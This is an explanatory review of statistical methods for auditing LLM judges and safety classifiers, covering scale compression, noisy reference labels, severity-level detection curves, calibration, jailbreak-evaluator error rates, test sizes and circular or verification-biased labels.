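In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026), language models scored 597 clock drawings from a quick test for cognitive impairment, on a scale from 0 (unrecognizable) to 5 (accurate). At both ends of the scale, most of GPT-5's scores were one point closer to the middle than the label. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings labeled 0 and a 4 to 60 of the 100 drawings labeled 5. Adding 30 scored examples to the prompt raised its accuracy on drawings labeled 5 from 22% to 52%, but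 on drawings labeled 0 only from 35% to 41%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models avoid extreme scores. Wrong labels could explain part of the pattern, because the team treated every label as correct. The best evidence against this explanation is their comparison with an image model trained on labels from the same survey, since any wrong labels in the test set count against both models. GPT-5 erred towards the middle on 34.0% of the drawings and the trained model on 25.6%, a difference of only about 8 percentage points. GPT-5 also gave a 5 to 26 drawings labeled 4 but to only 22 labeled 5. If it were only avoiding extreme scores, it should still have given more 5s to drawings that deserved them than to drawings that didn't. GPT-5 and the people who set the labels may use different criteria to separate a 4 from a 5.

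### Do LLM judges compress the scale?

*LLM Judges as Raters*, a single-author preprint released by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli in August 2026, reports much larger compression in its essay audit. Twelve LLM judges each scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school-leaving exam, three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges averaged 62 points above the human scores on the 20% of essays that humans scored lowest, and 216 points below on the 20% that humans scored highest. Sunkavalli preregistered the audit but not this analysis, and warns that noise in the human scores inflates both figures.

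A rough calculation shows how much of the gap noise could produce. The twelve judges' biases average −88 points. One standard deviation of the human scores is about 180 points, because the audit equates a 133-point shift between two Claude Sonnet versions with 0.74 standard deviations. In a bell curve, the top and bottom fifths average 1.4 standard deviations from the mean, or about 252 points here. If the judges were 88 points too strict on every essay and otherwise tracked true quality perfectly, noise would raise their apparent bias on the weakest fifth by (1 − λ) × 252 points and lower it on the strongest fifth by the same amount.

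| Reliability of the human scores | Apparent bias, weakest fifth | Apparent bias, strongest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −88 | −88 |
| 0.77 | −30 | −146 |
| 0.62 | +8 | −184 |
| 0.45 | +51 | −227 |
| **Observed** | **+62** | **−216** |

Nobody can calculate the reliability of the ENEM scores, because the corpus gives one combined score per essay and no information about the raters. The values 0.62 and 0.77 are the lowest and highest correlations between two trained raters on ASAP, the English essays in the same audit. If the ENEM reliability is in that range, noise would produce between 42% and 69% of the 278-point fall from the weakest fifth to the strongest. For noise to produce nearly all of the fall, the reliability would have to be about 0.45, which is low but not impossible for practice essays that people corrected on websites. The 219-point spread between the judges does not depend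 on the reliability, since they all scored the same essays.

ASAP has two ratings per essay, so Sunkavalli could group the essays by one rater's scores and measure the judges' bias against the other's. Compression still appeared on essay sets 1 and 7, where all 11 remaining judges had negative slopes. It was absent on set 2 and reversed on set 8. As a check, Sunkavalli compared the two raters and found positive slopes on the sets with compression. This check adds little evidence, because sorting essays by a rater's own scores makes that rater appear to exaggerate.

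The strictness of the judges may explain some of what remained. Their scores averaged 31% of the scale below the human scores on set 7 and 24% on set 1, but only 14% on set 2 and 8% on set 8. A very strict judge scores both weak and very weak essays near the bottom of the scale, so their scores bunch together. Four sets are too few to establish this explanation.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three LLM judges and two "decision models", Jev and Decider, with human raters. The decision models return probabilities for a fixed list of answers and write no text. The nine test sets included essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. On all seven sets with graded scales, the judges' scores agreed more with one another than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that noise in the labels could cause this by itself.

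The paper examines compression on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners. Two trained raters scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits such as grammar, and the label is the rounded mean of their ratings. When the label rose by one level, the scores of Jev and the LLM judges rose by only 0.29 to 0.44. But when one rater's score rose by one level, the other's rose by only 0.50.

These numbers understate how far the judges are from the raters. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that the label averages two ratings, so it is less noisy than the single rating behind the 0.50. If the raters' errors are independent, one rating has a reliability of 0.50 and the mean of two has a reliability of 2 × 0.50 / (1 + 0.50) = 0.67. A judge that tracked true quality one for one would therefore have a slope of 0.67 against the label. Dividing the observed slopes by 0.67 gives 0.44 to 0.66. The true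 values are probably a little higher, because rounding the labels adds noise.

Some of the remaining compression again occurs because strict judges cannot score below the lowest level. GPT-5.6 Luna gave that level 376 times in 1,548 judgments, although only one label was that low. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave it 30 times, so the bottom of the scale affected its scores much less. Its score still rose by only about two thirds of a level for each one-level increase in quality.

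Rounding can also imitate a constant bias. In ELLIPSE, 46.8% of the labels lay halfway between two levels, and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded them up, which made Decider appear to score 0.46 levels too low. Decider scored 0.23 levels too low against the unrounded means, and its bias was practically zero when the halves were rounded down. The LLM judges scored too low against every version of the labels.

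Compression also varies with the task. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, compared Jev's scores with average human ratings. The standard deviation of Jev's scores was 0.58 times that of the human averages for humor but 1.10 times for the relevance of summaries. A regression slope equals the correlation multiplied by this ratio, so the correlation of 0.38 for relevance gave a slope of 0.42. Jev spread its relevance scores as widely as people did but often gave its high and low scores to different summaries. Stretching its scores to correct the flat slope would increase its errors.

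In these studies, some of the compression on ELLIPSE and two of the four ASAP sets is real, and how much is real on ENEM is unknown. None of the studies tested judgments of harm.

### Four ways to correct the slope

Evaluators can average ratings from more raters, split the raters into two groups, use Deming regression or draw a Bland-Altman plot. The table applies each method to two constructed classifiers, with the same variances as in the derivation. One classifier is perfect, and the other's score rises by 0.7 for each unit of severity, so the true slope of its bias is −0.30.

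| Method | Perfect classifier | Compressing classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One rating as the reference | −0.50 | −0.65 |
| Mean of five ratings | −0.17 | −0.42 |
| Split raters | 0 | −0.30 |
| Deming regression, correct error ratio | 0 | −0.30 |
| Deming regression, equal errors assumed | −0.38 | −0.61 |
| Bland-Altman plot, one rating | −0.40 | −0.78 |

**Averaging more raters.** If v is the ratio of one rater's error variance to the variance of true severity, and d is the largest dilution the evaluators can accept, they need

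k = v(1 − d) / d

raters per item. With v = 1 and d = 0.05, that means 19 raters. A pilot with two ratings per item is enough to estimate v. This method fails near the ends of a bounded scale. In the 0 to 4 example, unlimited raters would give truly harmless items an average of 0.2 and extreme items an average of 3.8. A perfect classifier would then seem to exaggerate, with a slope of +0.08. Using the most common rating instead of the mean avoids this.

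The evaluators sort the items by one rater's scores and measure bias against another's. For example, the items that rater 1 placed 2 units above the average have an average true severity of 1. Rater 2's errors are unrelated to rater 1's, so rater 2's scores for these items also average 1. The perfect classifier gives them an average of 1, so its measured bias is 1 − 1 = 0.

The compressing classifier gives the same items an average of 0.7, so its bias is −0.3. The evaluators should plot this bias at 1, which is rater 2's average, and not at 2, where rater 1 placed the items. Plotting it at 2 would halve the slope to −0.15. The equivalent formula for the classifier's response to severity is

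m = Cov(y, x₁) / Cov(x₂, x₁)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two raters' scores. It gives 1/1 = 1 for the perfect classifier and 0.7/1 = 0.7 for the compressing one.

This method needs at least two independent ratings per item. With six raters, the evaluators can sort by three and score with the other three, then swap the groups and average the results. The method fails if the raters discussed the items, because their errors are then related. It becomes unstable if the raters barely agree, because the denominator is close to zero. It has the same problem as averaging at the ends of the scale.

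**Deming regression.** Ordinary regression assumes that only the vertical variable contains errors. Deming regression allows errors in both and needs the ratio δ of the classifier's error variance to the reference's error variance:

m = [ s_yy − δs_xx + √( (s_yy − δs_xx)² + 4δs_xy² ) ] / (2s_xy)

Here s_xx and s_yy are the variances of the reference values and the scores, and s_xy is their covariance. The slope of the bias is m − 1. With one rating as the reference, the perfect classifier has s_xx = 2, s_yy = 1, s_xy = 1 and δ = 0, which gives m = 1. If the evaluators assume equal errors (δ = 1), m falls to 0.62.

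The ratio is hard to obtain for a text classifier. Two ratings per item give the raters' error variance, but rerunning the classifier doesn't reveal errors it repeats every time it scores the same item. Suppose a classifier always gives the same text the same score, and its scores track severity perfectly except for item-specific errors with a variance of 0.5. An evaluator who set δ to zero because the reruns agreed would get m = 1.5 and conclude that the classifier exaggerates severity by half. Splitting the raters is usually safer because it doesn't require the classifier's error variance.

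**Bland-Altman plots.** Medical researchers often compare two instruments by plotting the difference between their readings, y − x, against the mean of the two, (y + x)/2. The slope of this plot is

2(s_yy − s_xx) / (s_yy + s_xx + 2s_xy)

so it is zero whenever the scores and the reference values have equal variance. A Bland-Altman plot needs only one score and one reference value per item. It removes the artificial slope only if the classifier and the reference have equally large errors. Otherwise it can hide a real fault. A classifier with m = 0.7 and an error variance of 1.51 has a total variance of 0.49 + 1.51 = 2, the same as a single rating, so its plot would look flat. The plot is still useful for finding individual items with large disagreements.

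### Errors that every rater makes

All four methods deal with random errors that differ from rater to rater. Suppose a comment contains a coded slur that none of the raters knows. They all rate the comment 0, while a classifier that recognizes the slur rates it 3. A hundred more raters like them would also rate it 0. Splitting the raters into two groups would not help either, since both groups would make the same mistake, and their perfect agreement would suggest that the rating is free of error.

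In the earlier notation, each rating becomes t + s + e, where s is an error that all the raters share on that item. If s is unrelated to severity and has a variance of 0.25, splitting the raters gives a perfect classifier m = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so its bias still has a slope of −0.2. Unlimited raters would give the same result. The shared error can also grow with severity. If every rater avoids the top of the scale, so that ratings rise by only 0.8 for each unit of severity, a perfect classifier appears to exaggerate, with a slope of +0.25. (If the classifier shares the raters' error, the comparison misses it altogether.)

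ELLIPSE may contain shared errors of this kind. All the LLM judges scored grammar about one to two levels below its labels. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the trained raters judged grammar by the standard of other English learners, while the LLM judges were given a description of the top level as "native-like facility". If they are right, both raters applied the same unwritten convention, and comparing their scores could not reveal it. Rao and Callison-Burch propose giving the LLM judges sample essays for each level, or giving untrained people the judges' written descriptions.

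Comparing different kinds of raters can expose an error that raters of one kind share, which adding more raters of that kind would not. In the summary ratings that Agrawal and Mamidi used, Jev's scores correlated at 0.60 with the experts' average but only 0.06 with the crowd workers'. The correlation with the pooled reference was 0.38, which hides the difference. The correlations alone don't show whether the crowd workers were careless or had a different idea of relevance. Evaluators of a harm classifier could likewise compare crowd workers with people who know the coded language of the groups in the test set.

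## Error rates of yes/no verdicts at each severity level

To calculate bias, evaluators need a score to compare with the reference value. But most harm classifiers work as gates, which either flag an item or let it through. A news site that hides flagged comments, for example, uses only the verdict. For a gate, evaluators can replace bias with the share of items flagged at each severity level.

### The detection curve

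Plotted against severity, these shares form the classifier's detection curve. A common mathematical form for it is the logistic function:

P(flag) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(s − t)))

Here s is the item's severity, t is the severity at which the classifier flags half of the items, and a is the steepness of the curve. (If a is 1, this is the Rasch model for a single yes/no question, and t is the question's difficulty plus the rater threshold.)

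A classifier with a = 2 and t = 1.5 flags about 5% of harmless items. For these items s is 0, so the exponent is −2 × (0 − 1.5) = 3. Since exp(3) is about 20, the probability of a flag is 1/(1 + exp(3)), or about 1/21. The same calculation gives 27% at severity 1, 73% at severity 2 and 95% at severity 3. A classifier that always gives the same text the same verdict can still have a curve like this. In that case, it always flags about 27% of the texts at severity 1 and never flags the rest.

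The policy determines which of these flags are errors. If a site prohibits everything from level 2 upward, the classifier wrongly flags 5% of level 0 items and 27% of level 1 items, and it misses 27% of level 2 items and 5% of level 3 items. A perfect classifier's flag rate would jump from 0% at level 1 to 100% at level 2 instead of rising gradually.

The distance between the detection curve's 50% point and the rules' limit is a kind of bias, as it is on ASTM's gage performance curve. If the limit lies halfway between levels 1 and 2, a classifier with its 50% point at t = 1.9 is too lenient by 0.4 of a level. The width of the rise has a different cause on each curve. A gauge may accept a borderline part on one trial and reject it on the next, whereas a classifier's verdicts vary mostly between different texts of equal severity. Evaluators therefore need many texts per level to measure the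 width, as they do to measure bias.

Evaluators can estimate a and t by logistic regression of the verdicts on the reference values. Errors in the reference values flatten this curve just as they flatten a straight line. Suppose a perfect gate flags every item that truly belongs at level 2 or above and nothing else, and the reference values come from the earlier rater who was one level off 20% of the time. If equal numbers of items truly belong at each level, the gate will appear to flag 9% of the items rated 1 and only 90% of the items rated 2.

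### What a new cutoff can repair

Many gates calculate a score internally and flag everything above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff moves the detection curve left, so t falls. In the simplest case, the curve's steepness stays the same. The last column of the table shows a steeper curve for comparison.

| Severity | a = 2, t = 0.5 | a = 2, t = 1.5 | a = 2, t = 2.5 | a = 4, t = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
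| 0 | 27% | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 5% | 12% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 27% | 88% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 73% | 99.8% |

Lowering t from 1.5 to 0.5 cuts misses at level 2 from 27% to 5% but raises false alarms at level 1 from 27% to 73%. Reducing both kinds of error requires a steeper curve, which takes a better classifier or more context for each item.

Changing the cutoff can't correct a classifier that ranks items in the wrong order. If a politely worded recipe for poison scores lower than a crude insult, any cutoff low enough to catch the recipe will catch the insult too. The logistic function can hide this fault because it always rises toward 100%. Evaluators should plot the actual share of items flagged at each severity level next to the fitted curve.

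### Seven classifiers at four levels

Safety benchmarks rarely label severity, so few detection rates by level have been published. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) is an exception, with severity rubrics for 11 topics, including weapons, privacy, self-harm and misinformation. Each rubric has a safe level 0 and four levels of harm. For privacy, an educational discussion of data breaches is level 1, a general account of hacking methods is level 2, detailed instructions for spying on a person are level 3, and strategies for breaking into a government computer system are level 4.

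To build a test set, the team had language models rewrite harmful answers to fit each level, and human annotators kept the ones that matched the rubric. The resulting set has 988 expert-labeled answers, with 128, 302, 299 and 259 at levels 1 to 4. The table shows the share of answers at each level that each classifier called unsafe. The last column gives an estimate of t, found by drawing a straight line between the two levels whose shares fall on either side of 50%.

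| Classifier | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Half flagged at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BingoGuard | 19.3% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 68.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% | 1.6 |
| ShieldGemma | 14.7% | 69.9% | 93.6% | 94.3% | 1.6 |
| MD-Judge | 17.2% | 62.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% | 1.7 |
| WildGuard | 6.5% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 83.4% | 2.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 2.1 |
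| Llama Guard 2 | 8.5% | 39.7% | 73.4% | 65.6% | 2.3 |

Detection rises sharply up to level 3 and then levels off. It falls between levels 3 and 4 for WildGuard and both versions of Llama Guard, but only Llama Guard 2's fall of 7.8 points is large relative to its standard error, at about twice its size. Yin and colleagues suspect that WildGuard's training data consisted mostly of level 3 and level 4 content, which would explain poor results at levels 1 and 2 but not a fall at level 4. Detection may also level off because of how the rubrics define the levels. The step from level 3 to level 4 often changes who could be harmed or whether the answer endorses the harm, and neither change necessarily makes an answer easier to recognize.

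It is unclear whether the low rates at level 1 reflect errors. For hate, level 1 includes official statistics and neutral mentions of ethnicity or religion, which are safe on Microsoft's scale. Yin and colleagues left level 1 answers out of the training data for BingoGuard's yes/no verdict, partly because such answers may count as safe in other benchmarks. A site with a policy like Microsoft's could read the level 1 column as false alarm rates on sensitive but permitted content.

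The test set contains no level 0 answers, so the scores don't measure how often a classifier flags ordinary text. A program that flagged everything would score 100% in every column. BingoGuard may also have had an advantage, because its training data came from models trained on the same pool of rewritten answers that the test set was drawn from. Some of the gradual rise between levels probably comes from mislabeled answers, since agreement among labelers was imperfect (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67 on a sample of 200 answers that at least three people labeled).

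### Confidence is not severity

When a safety classifier writes its verdict, developers can read off the probability it gave to the word "unsafe". A probability of 0.99 does not necessarily indicate more extreme content than 0.6. Yin and colleagues measured this probability on the unsafe answers in their test set. For MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3, the average did not rise steadily with severity. For Llama Guard 3 and BingoGuard, it was above 0.9 at every severity level.

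These averages must cover only the answers that the classifiers flagged. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 10% of the level 1 answers, so its average over all of them could not be above 0.55. Leaving out the unflagged answers removes most of the low probabilities and weakens any link between probability and severity. Over all the answers, the probability must rise somewhat with severity, because the detection rates do.

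Another check, which doesn't have this problem, compared the order of the probabilities with the order of the severity levels for 279 requests that each had several answers of different severity. The orders disagreed for 20% of the requests with Llama Guard 3, 25% with MD-Judge and 29% with BingoGuard. Random probabilities would disagree with the levels for at least half the requests, so the probability carries some information about severity, but not enough to replace a severity score.

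Hartmann and colleagues gave a similar warning about toxicity scores. Yin and colleagues suspect the cause is training on yes/no labels, which don't record severity. A site that wants to hide only severe comments should therefore use a classifier that outputs a severity level, rather than raise the cutoff on a yes/no classifier. BingoGuard predicts a level as a separate task and reached an average F1 score of 78 across the levels, where 100 means that it labeled every answer with the correct level. GPT-4o reached 54 with five examples in its prompt.

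### Calibration

Confidence can still be a useful measure of certainty. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, evaluators sort the verdicts into confidence bands, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of verdicts.

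*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured calibration on seven public safety benchmarks, with about 200 items from each, half of them harmful. The table shows the five general-purpose models in the main ranking.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | Calibration error | On harmful items | On harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 0.073 | 0.264 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.139 |
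| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 0.085 | 0.322 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 |

OLMo has the lowest overall calibration error but misses more than half of the harmful items. Llama is almost perfectly calibrated on harmful items but badly calibrated on harmless ones, most of which it flags as harmful. An overall calibration error, like an average bias, can therefore hide opposite results in different parts of the severity range.

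All the general-purpose models were overconfident. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every verdict by a constant. The constant for Llama was 9.0, which lowers a confidence of 99% (log-odds of 4.6) to about 62% (log-odds of 0.51). Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, depending on the model. But the verdicts didn't change, because dividing log-odds by a positive number never moves a probability across 50%. Llama still flagged 85% of the harmless items after the correction.

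Calibration also depends on how common harmful content is. Suppose a classifier gives an item an 80% probability of being harmful, or odds of 4 to 1, and this figure is accurate on a test set that is half harmful. In traffic that is 1% harmful, with the same kinds of harmful and harmless items, the odds fall to 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%. A developer should therefore recalibrate the classifier on the traffic it will handle.

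Confidence is useful for choosing items for human review. When Hu set aside the least confident half of the verdicts, Gemma's error rate on the remaining half was 8.4%, compared with 17.3% on all items. OLMo's was still 24.7%, because many of its misses had high confidence.

Safety-Flag doesn't divide harmful items by severity, so it gives only two points on each model's detection curve. It also omits some of the hardest items. ToxiGen, one of the seven benchmarks, has human toxicity ratings from 1 to 5, and Hu excluded items rated 3. In the earlier example with a = 2 and t = 1.5, the error rate would be 5% on a test with equal numbers of items at severities 0 and 3. Adding the same number at each of severities 1 and 2 would raise it to 16%.

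The rates also depend on the prompt and the test set. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", 4 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark changed in whether the model erred more toward false alarms or misses. ShieldGemma missed about half of the harmful items in *Safety-Flag* but a quarter of the answers in BingoGuard's test set. Hu notes that ShieldGemma's policy covers four types of harm.

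### Partial compliance

For refusals, the middle of the severity range consists of answers that partly comply. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tests six automated evaluators that judge whether a language model gave users the harmful help they asked for. One of its two datasets has 400 pairs of requests and answers. Three annotators labeled each pair as a failed, partly successful or successful attempt to get harmful help, with inter-annotator agreement (alpha) of 0.82.

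When Mu counted partial success as success, an evaluator called JADES agreed with the annotators on 92.3% of the pairs and raised false alarms on 5.8% of the failed attempts. StrongReject was 89.5% accurate and HarmBench 88.3%. JADES and StrongReject both break the judgment into parts. JADES splits the request into weighted questions and scores how well the answer covers each one, while StrongReject checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. Mu cautions that JADES and this dataset come from the same team, but JADES did best on the other dataset too.

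The error rates would change if partial success counted as failure. In an invented example, 200 of 400 attempts fail, 80 partly succeed and 120 succeed. An evaluator labels as successes 10 of the failed attempts, 56 of the partly successful ones and 114 of the successful ones.

| Treatment of partial success | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as success | 30 of 200 (15%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 90% |
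| Counts as failure | 6 of 120 (5%) | 66 of 280 (24%) | 82% |
| Left out | 6 of 120 (5%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 95% |

The evaluator gives the same verdicts in every row. Reporting the share of each class that it labels as successes, here 5%, 70% and 95%, is clearer. These are three points on a detection curve for compliance, and readers can apply their own policy to the middle one.

Evaluators who change how they count partial success should also change the cutoff. JADES scores answers from 0 to 1, and its published cutoffs of 0.25 and 0.75 separate failure, partial success and full success. An answer that fully covers one of a request's three equally important parts and ignores the others scores 0.33, so it is a success with a cutoff of 0.25 and a failure with a cutoff of 0.75.

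A low cutoff can produce high failure rates. In *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge graded the harm in simulated counseling conversations from 1 to 5, and any grade of 2 or higher counted as a safety failure. The failure rates for eight models ranged from 91% to nearly 100%. These rates don't separate failures graded 2 from those graded 5.

### The error rates of the MLCommons evaluator

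MLCommons, an industry consortium, tests how often language models give prohibited answers, both to plain requests and to requests reworded to get past their safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of LLM judges that scores each answer from 0 to 2 on two scales. Legitimization measures whether the answer treats the harmful behavior as acceptable, and enablement measures how much practical help it gives. For most types of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation. An answer that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it scores 0 for legitimization and 2 for enablement, so it counts as a violation. An answer that gives only background knowledge can score 1 on both and pass.

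The panel passed 16.4% of the answers that humans labeled hazardous and flagged 37.9% of those they labeled safe. Maple and colleagues tuned it to keep misses low, which raises false alarms, and they say both rates are above their target. They consider the panel stable enough to rank systems against a common reference, but warn against treating the rates of unsafe answers as precise.

The 37.9% false alarm rate can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. If the panel had flagged that share of all safe answers and a larger share of the hazardous ones, it would have called at least 37.9% of all answers unsafe. It called 18.65% unsafe when the requests were reworded and 11.08% when they were plain. The human-labeled answers were probably harder to judge, perhaps because fewer of them were clear refusals. Correcting the benchmark's totals with the two error rates measured on them would therefore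 give the wrong result.

The 859 labeled answers came from only 15 original requests, so many are closely related. Nine reviewers labeled a first batch of 40, and a single reviewer labeled the rest. On those 40, agreement was 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 for legitimization and 0.63 for enablement, since reviewers who disagreed about a score often reached the same verdict. Maple and colleagues used the labeled set to choose the panel from several candidates. If they measured the error rates on the same answers, the rates are probably somewhat too low.

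### How many items each level needs

A classifier that catches all 60 extreme items in a test may still have a true miss rate well above zero. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses among n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5% and n = 60, this chance is 4.6%, so the upper limit on the true miss rate is about 5% at the usual 95% confidence. When a test finds no misses, this upper limit is approximately 3/n.

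| Items tested, with no misses | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The same limits apply to false alarms at level 0, where items are easy to collect. At every level, these limits assume that the items are unrelated rather than variants of one template.

Evaluators should also allow for chance misses. A classifier with a true miss rate of 1% has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 60 items, and a single miss raises the highest plausible miss rate from 5% to 7.7%. Testing 93 items and allowing one miss keeps that limit at 5%, and the same classifier would pass 76% of the time.

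Evaluators need many more labelled answers if they want results for each category of harm. BingoGuard's test set has 11 topics and four severity levels, so its 44 combinations average 22 answers each, and profanity has only eight answers across all four levels. Even a classifier that caught all 22 answers in one combination could have a true miss rate of 13%.

Extreme items are the hardest to test because they are rare and because a miss matters so much. If one message in 100,000 is a credible plan for an attack, evaluators would have to read about 6 million random messages to find 60. Searching with an existing classifier would be faster but would mostly find plans that classifiers already recognize. Writing new examples also has limits, since few people can write a realistic recipe for a nerve agent and nobody should circulate one. A developer who accepts a 5% miss rate for rude comments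 may want 0.1% for attack plans, and showing that a classifier meets that target takes 3,000 test items without a miss.

A fitted curve can't replace measurements on extreme items. Items near t give the most information about t, so a study can estimate the curve well from mild and moderate items, then extend it to extreme ones, where its predictions may be wrong. For Llama Guard 2, a logistic curve fitted to levels 1 to 3 of BingoGuard's test set predicts that the classifier will flag about 93% of level 4 answers, but it flagged 65.6%.

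Labeling errors also limit how accurately even a very large test can measure the miss rate. If 1% of the items labeled extreme are harmless, a perfect classifier will appear to miss 1% of the items with that label, and nobody could confirm a miss rate of 0.1%. Experts would need to check every item labeled extreme. If they checked only those the classifier passed, they would correct the labeling errors that count against it but leave those that count in its favor.

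## When the classifier helps to produce its own reference labels

A reference value is circular if the classifier under test, or a closely related one, helped to produce, select or revise that value. In the extreme case, the evaluators use the classifier's own scores as the reference. Every item then has y = x, so the measured bias is zero at every level, even if the classifier assigns scores at random.

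Partial circularity is harder to notice. Suppose a test set contains 100 mildly harmful items and a classifier misses 40 of them, so its true sensitivity at this level is 60%. The evaluators don't know that all 100 are harmful and rely on labels from another model, which also misses 40 and so labels only 60 as harmful. The measured sensitivity is the share of those 60 that the classifier flags, which depends on how many of the same items both systems miss.

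| Items that both miss | Flagged, of the 60 labeled harmful | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (the same items) | 60 | 100% |
| 28 | 48 | 80% |
| 16 (independent errors) | 36 | 60% |
| 0 | 20 | 33% |

The accuracy measurement is right only if the classifier's errors are independent of the errors in its reference labels. Random rater errors usually lower a good classifier's measured accuracy. Errors that the classifier shares with its reference labels are counted as correct answers, so they make a poor classifier look better than it is.

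Shared errors can also hide differences between severity levels. If both models miss the same 40 of 100 mild items and the same 5 of 100 severe items, measured sensitivity is 100% at both levels, but the true detection rates are 60% and 95%.

### Labels from a related model

Developers of safety classifiers have often used GPT-4 to label their training data, because human annotation costs much more. Training on these labels makes the evaluation circular only if GPT-4, or another classifier that learned from it, also labels the test set.

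*PAM* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for turning a written policy into a moderation filter. Language models write prompts and answers, some of which comply with the policy and some of which violate it. A panel of LLM judges then scores each answer from 1 (severe violation) to 5 (full compliance), and the average score becomes the "ground-truth label". The team trains the filter on 80% of this data and reserves 15% for testing. If the judges overlooked honey in recipes for vegans, the filter would learn to overlook it too, and the test would count this as correct because the same judges labelled the test data.

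The remedy is a test set labeled by people. Fatehkia and colleagues built four, covering content for children under 13, vegan diets, cultural norms and medical advice. The best version of the filter agreed with the human scores about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, with average intraclass correlations of 0.624 and 0.630 respectively (1 is perfect agreement).

Evaluators who have only a few human labels can use them to check whether the labeling model shares the classifier's errors. They count the harmful items that both miss and compare that count with the number expected by chance. In the opening example, 16 shared misses would be expected by chance, so finding 30 would show that the model's labels overstate the classifier's accuracy.

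### Reviewing only what the classifier flagged

Moderators usually review the items that a classifier flags. Suppose 200 of a site's 10,000 comments are harmful, and the classifier flags 300 comments, of which 150 are harmful. If moderators read only those 300, they learn that the classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 50%. But they can't calculate its sensitivity, because the other 50 harmful comments are among the 9,700 that nobody read. If they used only the reviewed comments, they would get a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0% however accurate the classifier was, an error that medical statisticians call verification bias.

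The site can correct it by reading a random sample of the unflagged comments. A sample of 970, or one in ten, would contain about five harmful comments. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 50 misses and a sensitivity of 150/200, or 75%. With only five harmful comments in the sample, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 90%. Sampling more heavily just below the classifier's cutoff usually finds more misses for the same effort, but the analyst must then weight each comment by the inverse of its chance of selection. The sample still needs to include some of the lowest-scoring comments, because a politely worded threat might score that low.

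Online platforms face this problem under Article 15(1)(e) of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires them to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. But Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that the law doesn't specify which labels or dataset to use. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* standardized the reports. Under its template for the written part, platforms describe their automated tools, the tools' purposes and any safeguards. Davy writes in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the regulation doesn't define the metrics, and that the accuracy figures platforms have published so far are essentially meaningless.

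Platforms can choose how to measure their error rate, and successful appeals are convenient because platforms already count them. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 200 of them wrongly, so its true error rate is 20%. Twenty of the wronged users appeal and win, and another 20 users appeal and lose. The platform's estimate is 2% if it divides successful appeals by removals and 50% if it divides them by all appeals.

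Davy illustrates the difficulty with Meta's data. In late 2024 Meta's enforcement actions against nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled within a quarter, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy infers that wrongful removals rose at least somewhat. Nobody outside Meta can say by how much, because many people never appeal and some groups appeal more readily than others. In 2019 an expert group commissioned by Meta, then called Facebook, advised it to publish precision and sensitivity and not to rely on reversed appeals alone. Davy reports that Meta still hasn't done so, although it uses such measures internally.

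Appeals against removals also provide no information about harmful posts that stay online. Courthouse News reports that an EU appeals body reviewed more than 1,400 refusals to take down reported hate speech and overturned 70% of them. The share overturned ranged from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok. These figures cover only posts that somebody reported and then pursued through an appeal, so they aren't miss rates. They don't reliably rank the platforms either, since users of one platform may pursue only the clearest cases. A platform could estimate its miss rate by having people judge a random sample of all its posts, including those that nobody reported.

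### Annotators who see the verdict

Hartmann and colleagues recount that The New York Times adopted a comment moderation tool built with Jigsaw. If a tool of this kind displays a toxicity score beside each comment, moderators may follow the score when they are unsure. Their decisions can still be good for running a comments section, but they aren't independent labels for testing the classifier.

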